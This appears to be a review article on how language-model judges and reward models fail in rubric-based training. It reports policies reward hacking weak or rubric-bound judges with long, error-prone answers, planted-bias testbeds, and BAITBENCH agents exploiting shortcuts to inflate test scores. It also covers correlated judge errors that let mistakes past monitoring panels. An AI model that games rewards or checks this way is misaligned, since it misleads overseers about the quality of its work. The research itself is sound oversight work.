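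Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% in medicine under the weak judge and rose by about 25 points.

The rate is a share, so it can rise when real improvement slows, even if the number of wrong credits stays the same. Real improvement did slow in the medical run with the weak judge, where the panel's score climbed from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then stopped rising, while the training judge's score kept increasing.

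The rates for the strong judge are less certain, because the panel may be wrong in some of the cases where they disagree. The researchers compared all the judges' verdicts with pass-or-fail labels from medical experts, using a measure of agreement that gives passes and fails equal weight. The three panel judges scored between 79.7 and 80.9, and the strong judge scored 80.2, so these labels don't show that the panel was more accurate. The weak judge scored 76.3.

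The researchers also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. The paper's text says it lost 25% of its gain, but these scores give about 20%. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

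The researchers also sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by the kind of mistake the judge had made. In 36%, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a requirement with several parts. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions. The researchers suggest that these mistakes reflect general limits of grading by rubric rather than the blind spots of one model. However, the two judges graded answers from different policies, so the similar proportions do not show that the judges would make mistakes on the same items.

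### The same graders without the rubric

The strong judge's scores stayed close to the panel's, and the medical policy trained with it also did better on HealthBench. But when that policy was compared with the original model on 500 questions, the result depended on whether the graders had the rubric. The panel's three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

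The panel reached a majority both with and without the rubric on 432 questions. On 304 of these, it chose the trained model when using the rubric and the original model when not using it. The opposite happened on only eight.

The graders without the rubric also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
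| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. On questions where the policy's answers came to satisfy more of the criteria that reward including something, the answers also tended to contain more false claims, though not a higher proportion of false claims.

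### Why a better judge could not find the problem

The rubric's score depends only on the verdicts for its criteria. Suppose one answer meets 60% of the rubric by weight and contains no errors, while another meets 80% but makes three false claims on points that no criterion covers. A judge that never misreads a criterion gives them 0.6 and 0.8. Such judges from ten different companies would all prefer the second answer, and replacing a poor judge with a perfect one would make that result more certain. The panel models recognised the added faults when they graded without the rubric, but the rubric gave these faults little or no weight.

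In the rubrics the researchers analysed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% rewarded verified correctness or the absence of something undesirable. Training raised the rate at which answers met the presence criteria by 14.9 percentage points and lowered the rate for the other criteria by 2.0 points. Weighted by each group's share of the rubric, the gain was about 13.4 points and the loss less than 0.2.

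The paper's explanation is that useful content is easier to list than all the ways an answer can mislead or wander. This is presented as a plausible mechanism because the experiments did not include retraining the model with a more balanced rubric.

A rubric written by different people may have the same imbalance. The physicians who wrote HealthBench's rubrics put 76% of the weight on criteria that check whether something is present, and the trained model's HealthBench score rose by about half. But when the panel graded answers to HealthBench questions without a rubric, it still gave the original model slightly higher overall marks than the trained model, 4.64 against 4.41.

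Training with a stronger judge still reduced the damage. In medicine, the overall score GPT-5.4 gave without a rubric fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31. The smaller drops may partly reflect the strong judge's remaining mistakes, so they can't be attributed to rubric error alone. Gupta and Joshi describe separating the two kinds of error as an open problem.

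### Do the graders just prefer short answers?

Graders without a rubric have biases too, and the instructions for these graders favoured short answers. They had to score conciseness as one of the qualities, and to mark a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. The scale for factual correctness was based on the number of errors, so an answer three times as long with the same proportion of false claims would score lower. The graders could weigh the qualities as they liked in the overall mark, but the prompt had already directed their attention to length.

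People who want a quick, reliable reply may agree with those instructions, while a doctor who wants every possibility listed may not. Human grading could have helped to settle this, but nobody in the study compared the trained model's answers with the original's. Its experts only judged whether answers from older GPT-4 models met individual criteria, and the rubrics were different.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives better evidence because it measured the fall with physician-written criteria. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics from RubricHub and graded the model on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the detailed criteria specific to each question, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a second set, which covers matters such as whether an emergency referral is clear. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied both sets. Its agreement with physicians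 was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician.

One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in a long text. So a judge with a rubric can detect this kind of damage if the criteria cover it.

Length alone doesn't explain the fall. Halving the length limit in training made answers 42% shorter, but the score on the second set reached only 27.1. Those answers were still more than twice as long as the original model's, so even shorter ones might have scored higher.

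The same study shows that results can depend heavily on the grader. Without a rubric, both graders preferred the untrained model in medicine: DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 66% of the pairs where it reached a stable decision, and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. In science, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of such pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in only 1%. The trained model's science answers were more complete but less focused, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro apparently judged the extra length worthwhile. In creative and other writing, both graders strongly preferred the trained model.

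### Ways to catch or limit judge error

The panel needs three expensive judges at every checkpoint, so the Scale AI researchers also looked for a cheaper warning sign. They show the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each question. They then calculate how likely the policy would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. The self-internalization gap is the average difference, per token (a word or piece of a word):

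gap = log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with it.

If a typical token has probability 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is ln 0.4 − ln 0.5, or about −0.22. As the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric, the gap moves towards zero.

Within each of the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped improving partway through training, but nothing in the judge's own score indicated that training should stop. In medical runs with policies of three sizes, stopping when the gap peaked lost at most 0.13% on the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping when the training judge's score peaked.

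The gap can reveal errors in the judge because it doesn't use the judge, but it can miss errors in the rubric because it does use the rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept improving to the end of training, so a developer who relied on it would have continued training, even though the graders without the rubric preferred the original model.

*Rubric Dropout* (August 2026) tries to make a judge's weaknesses harder to exploit. At each training step, it removes a random share of the criteria from the reward and scores all answers to the same question on the rest. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is removed.

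Suppose one answer beats its rivals by 4 points on a single criterion, and another beats them by 1 point on each of four. If training drops each criterion half the time, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 points for the first and 1 point for the second. The reward for broad improvement is therefore steadier. The paper offers this as intuition, not as a proven mechanism.

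The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and evaluated them with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With no rubric criteria dropped, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical model peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Dropping 60% did slightly worse in medicine than dropping none.

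Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Most results come from a single training run. The largest medical gain was 3.0 points, for the 4-billion-parameter model. When the researchers repeated that run, the model scored 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout.

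Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same thing and training drops each independently half the time, all three are absent only one time in eight. A variant that drops similar criteria together scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout. Neither version can add a criterion that the rubric lacks. Both judges in the study graded with rubrics, so the study did not test whether graders without a rubric would still prefer the original model.

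In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases so that they could study judge error with a known cause. Their testbed, released in June 2026, adds 0.5 to an ordinary rubric score whenever an answer has a chosen feature: particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a fixed format. They record the ordinary score separately, so they can see when the policy starts to optimize for the bonus instead.

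The policy exploited the bias in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to find a feature sooner if the feature was common in good answers. On health questions, blessing phrases were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, and the policy began exploiting them at step 68. Self-praise was less common in good answers, and the policy didn't begin exploiting it until step 460. Even so, the policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for a policy trained without a bonus.

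One result suggests that an outside benchmark can share a planted bias. In the instruction-following runs, the self-praise bonus lowered the score on a strict instruction-following test from 33.3 to 23.7. But on Arena-Hard, the self-praising policy scored 10.5, higher than the 8.5 scored by the policy trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge model favors some of the same habits.

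They also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of exploitation, without access to the hidden bonus. It found a starting point in all six runs, and its best version was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined separate checkpoints missed three runs. The comparison covered only runs where exploitation had occurred, so it doesn't measure false alarms. The ordinary score also comes from a judge with the same rubric, so the testbed can expose the planted judge errors but not the rubric's omissions.

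### Changing the rubric

Correcting a rubric error means changing what the reward counts. The Scale AI researchers suggest adding criteria for specific faults or giving more weight to existing ones, but they tested neither. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested changes of this kind and argues that missing criteria are only part of the problem. In a weighted sum, a policy can miss the most important decision and make up the points by meeting easy, less important criteria. In that paper's experiment, keeping every criterion word for word but giving credit only when a whole group of them was met raised the score on the second set of physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss.

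Their full method also rewrites each group as a short description with a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8. Adding one more criterion, that the answer should address what the person asked and stay within scope, raised the score to 43.1. The researchers don't count this gain as part of their method, because the added criterion is close to what the physicians' criteria check. Even with the added criterion, the trained model remained 11 points below the untrained one.

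## How often language-model judges make the same mistakes

The Scale AI panel drew its three judges from three companies. Many developers choose panels this way, hoping that models from different makers will make mistakes on different items. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and compared each pair of models only on the questions both got wrong. If the models make errors independently, they should often pick different wrong answers.

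| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, from Stanford | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Chance agreement is lower on the Hugging Face leaderboard because most of its questions have ten options, while those on HELM have four. All the Hugging Face pairs and 97.5% of the HELM pairs agreed more often than expected by chance. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer both got about 22% of the HELM questions wrong and gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

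Models from the same company shared more errors, but the effect was modest. On Hugging Face, coming from the same company raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. On HELM, coming from the same company added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered more. When two HELM models of average accuracy from different companies both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The predicted figure was 74% if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. So a developer who builds a panel from each company's best model may get more overlap in errors than one who picks weaker models.

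### How a shared mistake becomes a wrong grade

Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges. The judge answers each question itself and marks another model's answer as correct if the two match. It therefore gives credit for a wrong answer that it would also have given, and withholds credit for a right answer that it would have missed. Let b be the share of questions that both get right, w the share that both get wrong, and g how often they agree when both are wrong. Then

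accuracy according to the judge = b + g·w.

Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions and g is 60%, as on HELM. The other figures in this example are invented.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Both right (b) | 55% | 76% |
| Model right, judge wrong | 5% | 14% |
| Both wrong (w) | 15% | 6% |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 64% | 79.6% |

The judge overrates the weaker model by 4 points and underrates the stronger one by about 10, so a true gap of 30 points shrinks to about 16. If the weaker model and the judge had agreed on wrong answers only a third of the time, the rate expected by chance, the judge would have given the weaker model exactly 60%.

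Each real judge also overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones. Kim and colleagues recommend using correct answers to measure the error separately for each pair of judge and model, because the size of the error depends on how much the two overlap.

### A measure of similarity

Agreement on joint errors leaves out how often two models are wrong together in the first place. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that includes both. They call it CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

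CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the chance that the two models give the same answer, averaged over all questions. For a question with options o, it is the sum of p₁(o)·p₂(o), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the models assign to each option. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, and every question has k options, then

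c_exp = a₁·a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1).

A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, a negative value means they agree less often than that, and 1 means they always agree.

Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, and only their final answers are known. Each is right on 80 questions, with both right on 70 and both wrong on 10. Expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3 = 0.653. If they give the same wrong answer on all ten joint errors, they agree on 80 questions, and CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/0.347 = 0.42. If they give different wrong answers on all ten, they agree on 70, and CAPA is 0.13.

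An older measure, error consistency, records only whether each answer was right or wrong, so it gives 0.38 in both cases. Whether the wrong answers match matters on a panel, because two mistaken judges can outvote a third only if they give the same wrong answer.

### Judges that favour similar models

By 2024, Panickssery, Bowman, Feng and others had found that language models favour their own outputs when grading. Goel and colleagues note that leaderboards dealt with this bias by leaving the judge out of the ranking, and tested whether judges also favour other models that resemble them.

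Thirty-nine models answered 8,707 hard questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. The multiple-choice answers gave each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-form answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its own family, as right, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version (41% versus 51%).

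Goel and colleagues found that the more similar a model was to a judge, the higher the judge tended to score it, with an average correlation of 0.84 across all nine judges. Accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, which could explain much of this. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, and it was generally lower for the larger judges.

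A judge that relies on its own knowledge will approve a mistake it would have made itself, as in the arithmetic above, so this bias can arise even if the judge doesn't recognise or favour a familiar style. Goel and colleagues caution that they have shown only a correlation. To show a cause, they would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which nobody can do reliably.

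### Learning from another model's labels

Similarity also matters when one model labels the training data for another. Goel and colleagues studied weak-to-strong training, in which a small model that has learned a task labels examples and a larger model trains on those labels. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, the larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, although the small models that labeled their training data averaged only 79.2%.

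The larger model gained more on tasks where the two models had differed more at the start. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the models' difference in accuracy.

To see what the larger models had learned from the small ones, the researchers also trained versions of the larger models on correct labels. The models trained on the small models' labels correctly answered 42% of the test questions that the small models got right and these versions got wrong. They had therefore learned some things that training on correct labels had not taught them, and they could not have learned these from small models that made the same mistakes as the larger ones.

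### Errors converge as models improve

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. On two benchmarks, the more accurate groups had higher CAPA, so their mistakes overlapped more. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The researchers also looked at a few models built on Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer design, and found little sign that a new architecture would reverse the trend. They consider their analysis of the causes preliminary.

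A panel of better models can make fewer joint errors even when their errors are more correlated. Suppose two judges each miss 40% of bad cases, with an error correlation of 0.3. They both miss the same case 23.2% of the time. Two better judges that each miss 10%, with a correlation of 0.5, both miss only 5.5% of bad cases. But the second judge in the better pair is hardly better at catching what the first one missed. It misses 55% of those cases, compared with 58% in the weaker pair.

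### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli, a researcher at Apple, measured how such overlap affects a panel of judges. The nine judges came from seven companies and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, each judge read two statements and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "a man is playing a guitar on a stage" neither implies nor contradicts "a man is performing for a large crowd". Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the most common label as correct.

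Kohli repeated the test on SNLI, a second dataset of the same kind, and on AlphaNLI, where the judge picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. A fourth test used RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers to a request and the benchmark includes the correct choice. Each test had 1,000 items.

| | MNLI (main test) | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
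| Effective number of judges | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Accuracy of the panel's majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy predicted for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

To make the predictions in the last row, Kohli first recorded how often each judge mistook each label for each of the others, separately for items on which people disagreed a little, a moderate amount or a lot. A simulation then drew each judge's vote independently from those rates and took the majority, 10,000 times per item. In the main test, the real panel scored 22 points lower than the simulated one.

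All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges should have all been wrong on fewer than one. The nine gave the same label on 319 items, and that label was wrong on 29 of them, so the panel was 90.9% accurate when unanimous. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such items, so a developer who trusted unanimous verdicts would have accepted hundreds of times as many errors as independence predicts.

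Choosing judges from different companies did not help much. The average correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same company and 0.39 between judges from different companies. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven companies, the effective number of judges fell to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. For six of the judges, removing that judge alone from the full panel raised the panel's accuracy, by up to 1.3 points.

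Changing how the votes were weighted also gained little, and no weighting can correct the panel when all nine judges choose the same wrong label. Kohli tried the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, and a method that weights judges by their accuracy on labelled items. At best, these closed 11% of the gap to the predicted accuracy. A third method, which set the weights from the correlations between judges, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI.

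Comparing the majority vote with the best single judge is somewhat unfair, because Kohli needed the correct labels to identify that judge. A developer without labels could easily pick one of the nine that did worse than the majority vote.

### A panel that beat its best judge

*SynthAVE* found a clearer benefit from voting, even though its judges' errors were about as correlated as Kohli's. Researchers at Amazon asked language models to check statements about products, such as whether a description supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. They used seven models with three prompts each, and the resulting 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The majority vote was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single configuration.

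Using different model families reduced shared errors more than rewording the prompt did. Errors correlated at 0.53 between two prompts given to the same family and at 0.34 between different families. Three votes from three families were 91.8% accurate on average, while three prompts given to one family were 89.9% accurate.

Unanimous verdicts were also more reliable here. A person checked 100 items on which all 21 configurations agreed and found no errors, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%. The sample included only items where the panel also agreed with the label the item's generator had intended.

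The comparison somewhat favours the panel, because the researchers accepted a label without human review whenever the panel's majority matched the intended label. If a single judge correctly disagreed with the majority on such an item, the scoring counted the judge as wrong. The researchers estimate that accepting labels this way left about 2.1% of the final labels wrong. With those labels corrected, the panel would still beat the best single configuration unless that configuration had been right on about three quarters of them.

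The product task is more clearly defined than the one in Kohli's main test, where even people often disagreed. That may explain why voting helped more on the product task, though the studies also used different models. Since two panels with similar effective numbers gave such different results, a developer can't tell from the effective number alone whether a panel will beat its best member.

### Two kinds of rubric judge

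The judges in these studies are all language models that write text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests whether a judge with a different design makes different mistakes. It compares two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three fast, inexpensive language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A decision model reads a question with a fixed set of permitted answers and returns a probability for each, without writing an explanation. The judges graded about 5,000 pairs of an answer and a rubric criterion, all of which humans had also graded.

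The researchers took each decision model's most confident mistakes, 12 from each of seven sets of graded material, and checked how the three language models had graded the same items. They estimated how often each language model would repeat a mistake by chance from how often it gave that wrong grade to other items with the same criterion and human grade.

| Decision model | Language-model verdicts that repeated its mistake | Expected if errors were independent |
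|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% (242 of 252) | 50.3% |
| Perplexity's Decider | 86.5% (218 of 252) | 47.9% |

This overlap limits the accuracy of a common money-saving setup, in which a cheap judge grades everything and passes only its uncertain cases to a more expensive one. The cheap judge's confident mistakes never reach the second judge, which would have repeated most of them anyway. In simulations with the three language models as second judges, this setup was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, although it often cut costs by more than half.

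The two designs may make some of the same errors because of how they were trained. Perplexity's published training code uses a model closely related to GPT-5.6 Luna to label some of the Decider's examples. Jev's maker has not disclosed what data Jev was trained on.

Shared mistakes may also come from the rubric. The human graders had each benchmark's own instructions, while the judges all read shorter versions that Rao and Callison-Burch had written. In a set of essays by English learners, 36% of the human grades were at the top two levels, compared with no more than about 4% of the grades from Jev or any of the language models. People may have followed conventions that the shorter versions left out, so that every judge missed them, though the researchers describe this explanation as exploratory. But in one of its modes, the Decider matched the human grades on these essays 51.0% of the time,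 almost as often as the human graders matched one another (51.4%), so the missing conventions did not affect every judge equally.

### What agreement between judges can establish

Researchers often cite agreement between their judges as evidence that the verdicts are reliable. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents small machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the public test score but did not work on hidden data. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then judged whether each agent had engaged in reward hacking, and they agreed on 93.6% of 1,258 runs. The researchers also compared the judges' verdicts with human ones.

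People also reviewed some of the runs without seeing the judges' verdicts. Among 23 cases where the two judges agreed and the human reviewer reached a clear verdict, the judges' verdict matched the reviewer's in 18 (78%). The researchers had selected difficult cases, so the judges were probably more accurate on the rest. With only 23 cases, the 95% interval is wide, from about 58% to 90%.

Agreement between two judges does not measure their accuracy. When they give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so disagreement on 6.4% of runs means that their average error rate is at least 3.2%. The rate could be much higher, because both judges could be wrong on any number of the runs where they agree.

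Judges can also agree often because one verdict is much more common than the other. In one of the three kinds of task, Claude found reward hacking in only 12% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 21%. They agreed on 86% of runs, but they would have agreed on about 72% if each had flagged runs at random at those rates.

A third judge from another company, GLM-5.2, agreed with GPT-5.4 on 96.4% of all runs and with Claude on 93.5%. It used the same instructions as the other two, so it could not reveal a mistake in them. The instructions also gave every judge the agent's score on the hidden data, which made many cases easy to decide. That may be why Prasad and colleagues found no significant sign that Claude or GPT-5.4 was more lenient towards agents from its own family, in contrast to the bias Goel and colleagues measured.

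### Wrong or disputed labels

All these measurements depend on labels that may be wrong. If a label is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to share an error. This can produce some of the apparent convergence among better models, because as models improve, wrong labels account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

Suppose the answer key is wrong for 3% of four-option questions, and two models err independently and choose at random among the wrong options. If each model is truly right 60% of the time, they give the same answer on about 36% of the questions where the key marks both wrong, close to the 33% expected by chance. If each is right 90% of the time, they give the same answer on about 73% of such questions. CAPA has the same weakness to a lesser degree. In this example it would rise from 0.02 to 0.19, although the true value is 0 in both cases.

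Kim and colleagues treated the answer keys as correct. Key errors at this rate would explain little of the shared error among models that miss many questions, but they could explain much of the increase in overlap among the most accurate models. Checking the questions on which several strong models give the same "wrong" answer would help settle this.

Noisy human ratings have a similar effect. In another test by Kim and colleagues, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The researchers measured each model's error as its rating minus a human rating. The typical correlation between two models' errors was about 0.65. But if the human rating is a point too high, every model's error on that résumé is a point too low. If the human mistakes have the same variance as each model's own independent mistakes, the human mistakes alone produce a correlation of 0.5.

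In Kohli's main test, the most common label was sometimes only slightly more popular than the next. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were among the third of items on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's supposedly wrong answer. Some of these cases are better described as disputed than as errors.

Disagreement among people can't explain all of the overlap, though. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges were still equivalent to only about 2.7 independent ones. The judges also shared a tendency to choose "contradiction" where people chose another label. The panel did this on about half of the 51 items, although "contradiction" was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items.

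Kohli also compared the distribution of the nine votes with that of the 100 human labels, which doesn't require treating any label as correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between them averaged 0.19 on the least disputed third of items and 0.35 on the most disputed third. If people split 50%, 30% and 20% between the three labels, the average distance for nine people chosen at random would be about 0.18, so perhaps half of the distance on the most disputed items is ordinary sampling variation.

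The decision-model study has a similar problem. Among items that several people had graded, the graders disagreed on 62 of the 72 that Jev got wrong most confidently. The other ten are too few to support a firm estimate. But when all of Jev's mistakes are included, the language models repeated them more often than expected in all seven sets of material, by 19 to 34 percentage points in six of them.

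### How much item difficulty explains

Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts that separately built programs will fail together if some inputs are harder than others. Kohli tested this explanation using disagreement among people as the measure of difficulty. In the main test, difficulty explained 6.8% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one, or 13.5% when Kohli divided the items into ten levels instead of three. Across the three language tests, difficulty left at least 66% of the gap unexplained. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average correlation between judges' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.06. Goel and colleagues likewise found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

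In these results, items that people disagree on account for only part of the shared error. The rest could still come from items that are easy for people but hard for language models. If Kohli had followed Eckhardt and Lee and defined difficulty as the share of possible judges that would fail on an item, difficulty might have explained nearly all of the overlap.

The cause of shared mistakes doesn't change how many errors get past a particular panel, but it affects the remedy. If the judges learned the same mistakes from similar training data, a model with different training may help. If an item is hard for any language model, the developer needs a person, a calculation or some other kind of evidence.

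Kohli's comparison with people is harder to interpret. Ten human labels per item were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent raters, about twice the figure for the nine models. But Kohli drew those labels at random from the 100 for each item and scored them against the most common label among the same 100. This method could not detect a mistake that most people shared, because the most common label counted as correct. Drawing labels separately for each item also removed the effect of any individual's habits across items. The human figure therefore reflects only how much people disagreed on individual items and may overstate how independent a real group of raters would be.

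### Whether newer models differ

Most of the models Kim and Goel studied date from 2024 or earlier, and Kohli's newest are from 2025. The best evidence on later models comes from Rao and Callison-Burch, who repeated their test with a more expensive model from each of the three language-model companies. These models repeated 94.8% of Jev's most confident mistakes and 79.8% of the Decider's, compared with expected rates of 52.0% and 47.8%. But for Google and DeepSeek, the more expensive model was older than the fast one, so this was only partly a test of newer models.

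Longer reasoning did not make the judges' mistakes less alike either. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, the fast language models repeated 97.2% of Jev's confident mistakes when set to reason at greater length. In Kohli's main test, asking the judges to reason step by step raised their average error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Neither study included the most capable models available in late 2026, which may make too few mistakes on these benchmarks for anyone to measure the overlap well.

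## Averaging several reward models

Kohli's panel voted on a fixed set of items. Developers also use ensembles in training, where they combine the scores of several reward models and train the policy to raise the result. If one reward model overrates some kind of answer, the policy can gain by producing more of it. If the other models don't make the same mistake, their lower scores should remove most of that gain.

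In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of combining the scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean. The penalty is a constant times the variance of the scores. The invented scores below show how the rules differ when the constant is 0.5.

| Answer | Scores from five models | Mean | Minimum | Mean less penalty |
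|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 5, 4, 5, 4, 5 | 4.6 | 4 | 4.48 |
| Bad answer that fools one model | 14, 2, 3, 2, 4 | 5.0 | 2 | −5.4 |
| Bad answer that fools all five | 8, 7, 8, 7, 8 | 7.6 | 7 | 7.48 |

A single very large error raises the mean score of the answer that fools one model above the good answer's. Using the minimum or the penalty corrects this. But every rule gives its highest score to the answer that fools all five models, just as no cautious rule could save the robot when both of its sensors misread lava as the target.

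Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, reward hacking almost disappeared if they used the lowest of the five scores, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. This held even after they flipped a quarter of the training labels at random. When they trained a policy instead, they also needed a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model. However, a larger reward model supplied both the training labels and the scores that counted as the truth, so apart from the random flips, the labels contained no mistaken preferences that all five models could have learned.

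### Twenty-five reward models for each task

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google used real labels and got a less favourable result. They studied three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and summarising news articles without adding unsupported claims. For the first two, the reward models learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. For the news articles, they learned from pairs of texts labelled by whether one supports the other.

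The researchers pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. A "pretrain ensemble" takes one reward model from each of the five pretrained models, while a "finetune ensemble" takes five reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model.

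The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. They differed much more when each had to pick the best of 64 Reddit summaries. Two of the largest reward models chose the same summary 43% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 26% if they didn't.

Shared pretraining also hid some of the error. When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored the average improvement at 2.21 points. Reward models built from the same pretrained model scored it at 1.96 points, and those built from other pretrained models scored it at 1.68. A developer who checked the result against a model with the same pretraining would therefore have found 0.25 points of exaggeration, less than half of the 0.53 points found using a model with different pretraining.

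The ensembles helped. The researchers compared the selected Reddit summaries with ordinary ones from the same policy, using a larger reward model as the evaluator. The selected summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a finetune ensemble and 90.0% with a pretrain ensemble. For helpful replies, with 32 candidates, the figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%. These ensembles averaged their members' scores, which usually worked at least as well as the more cautious rules.

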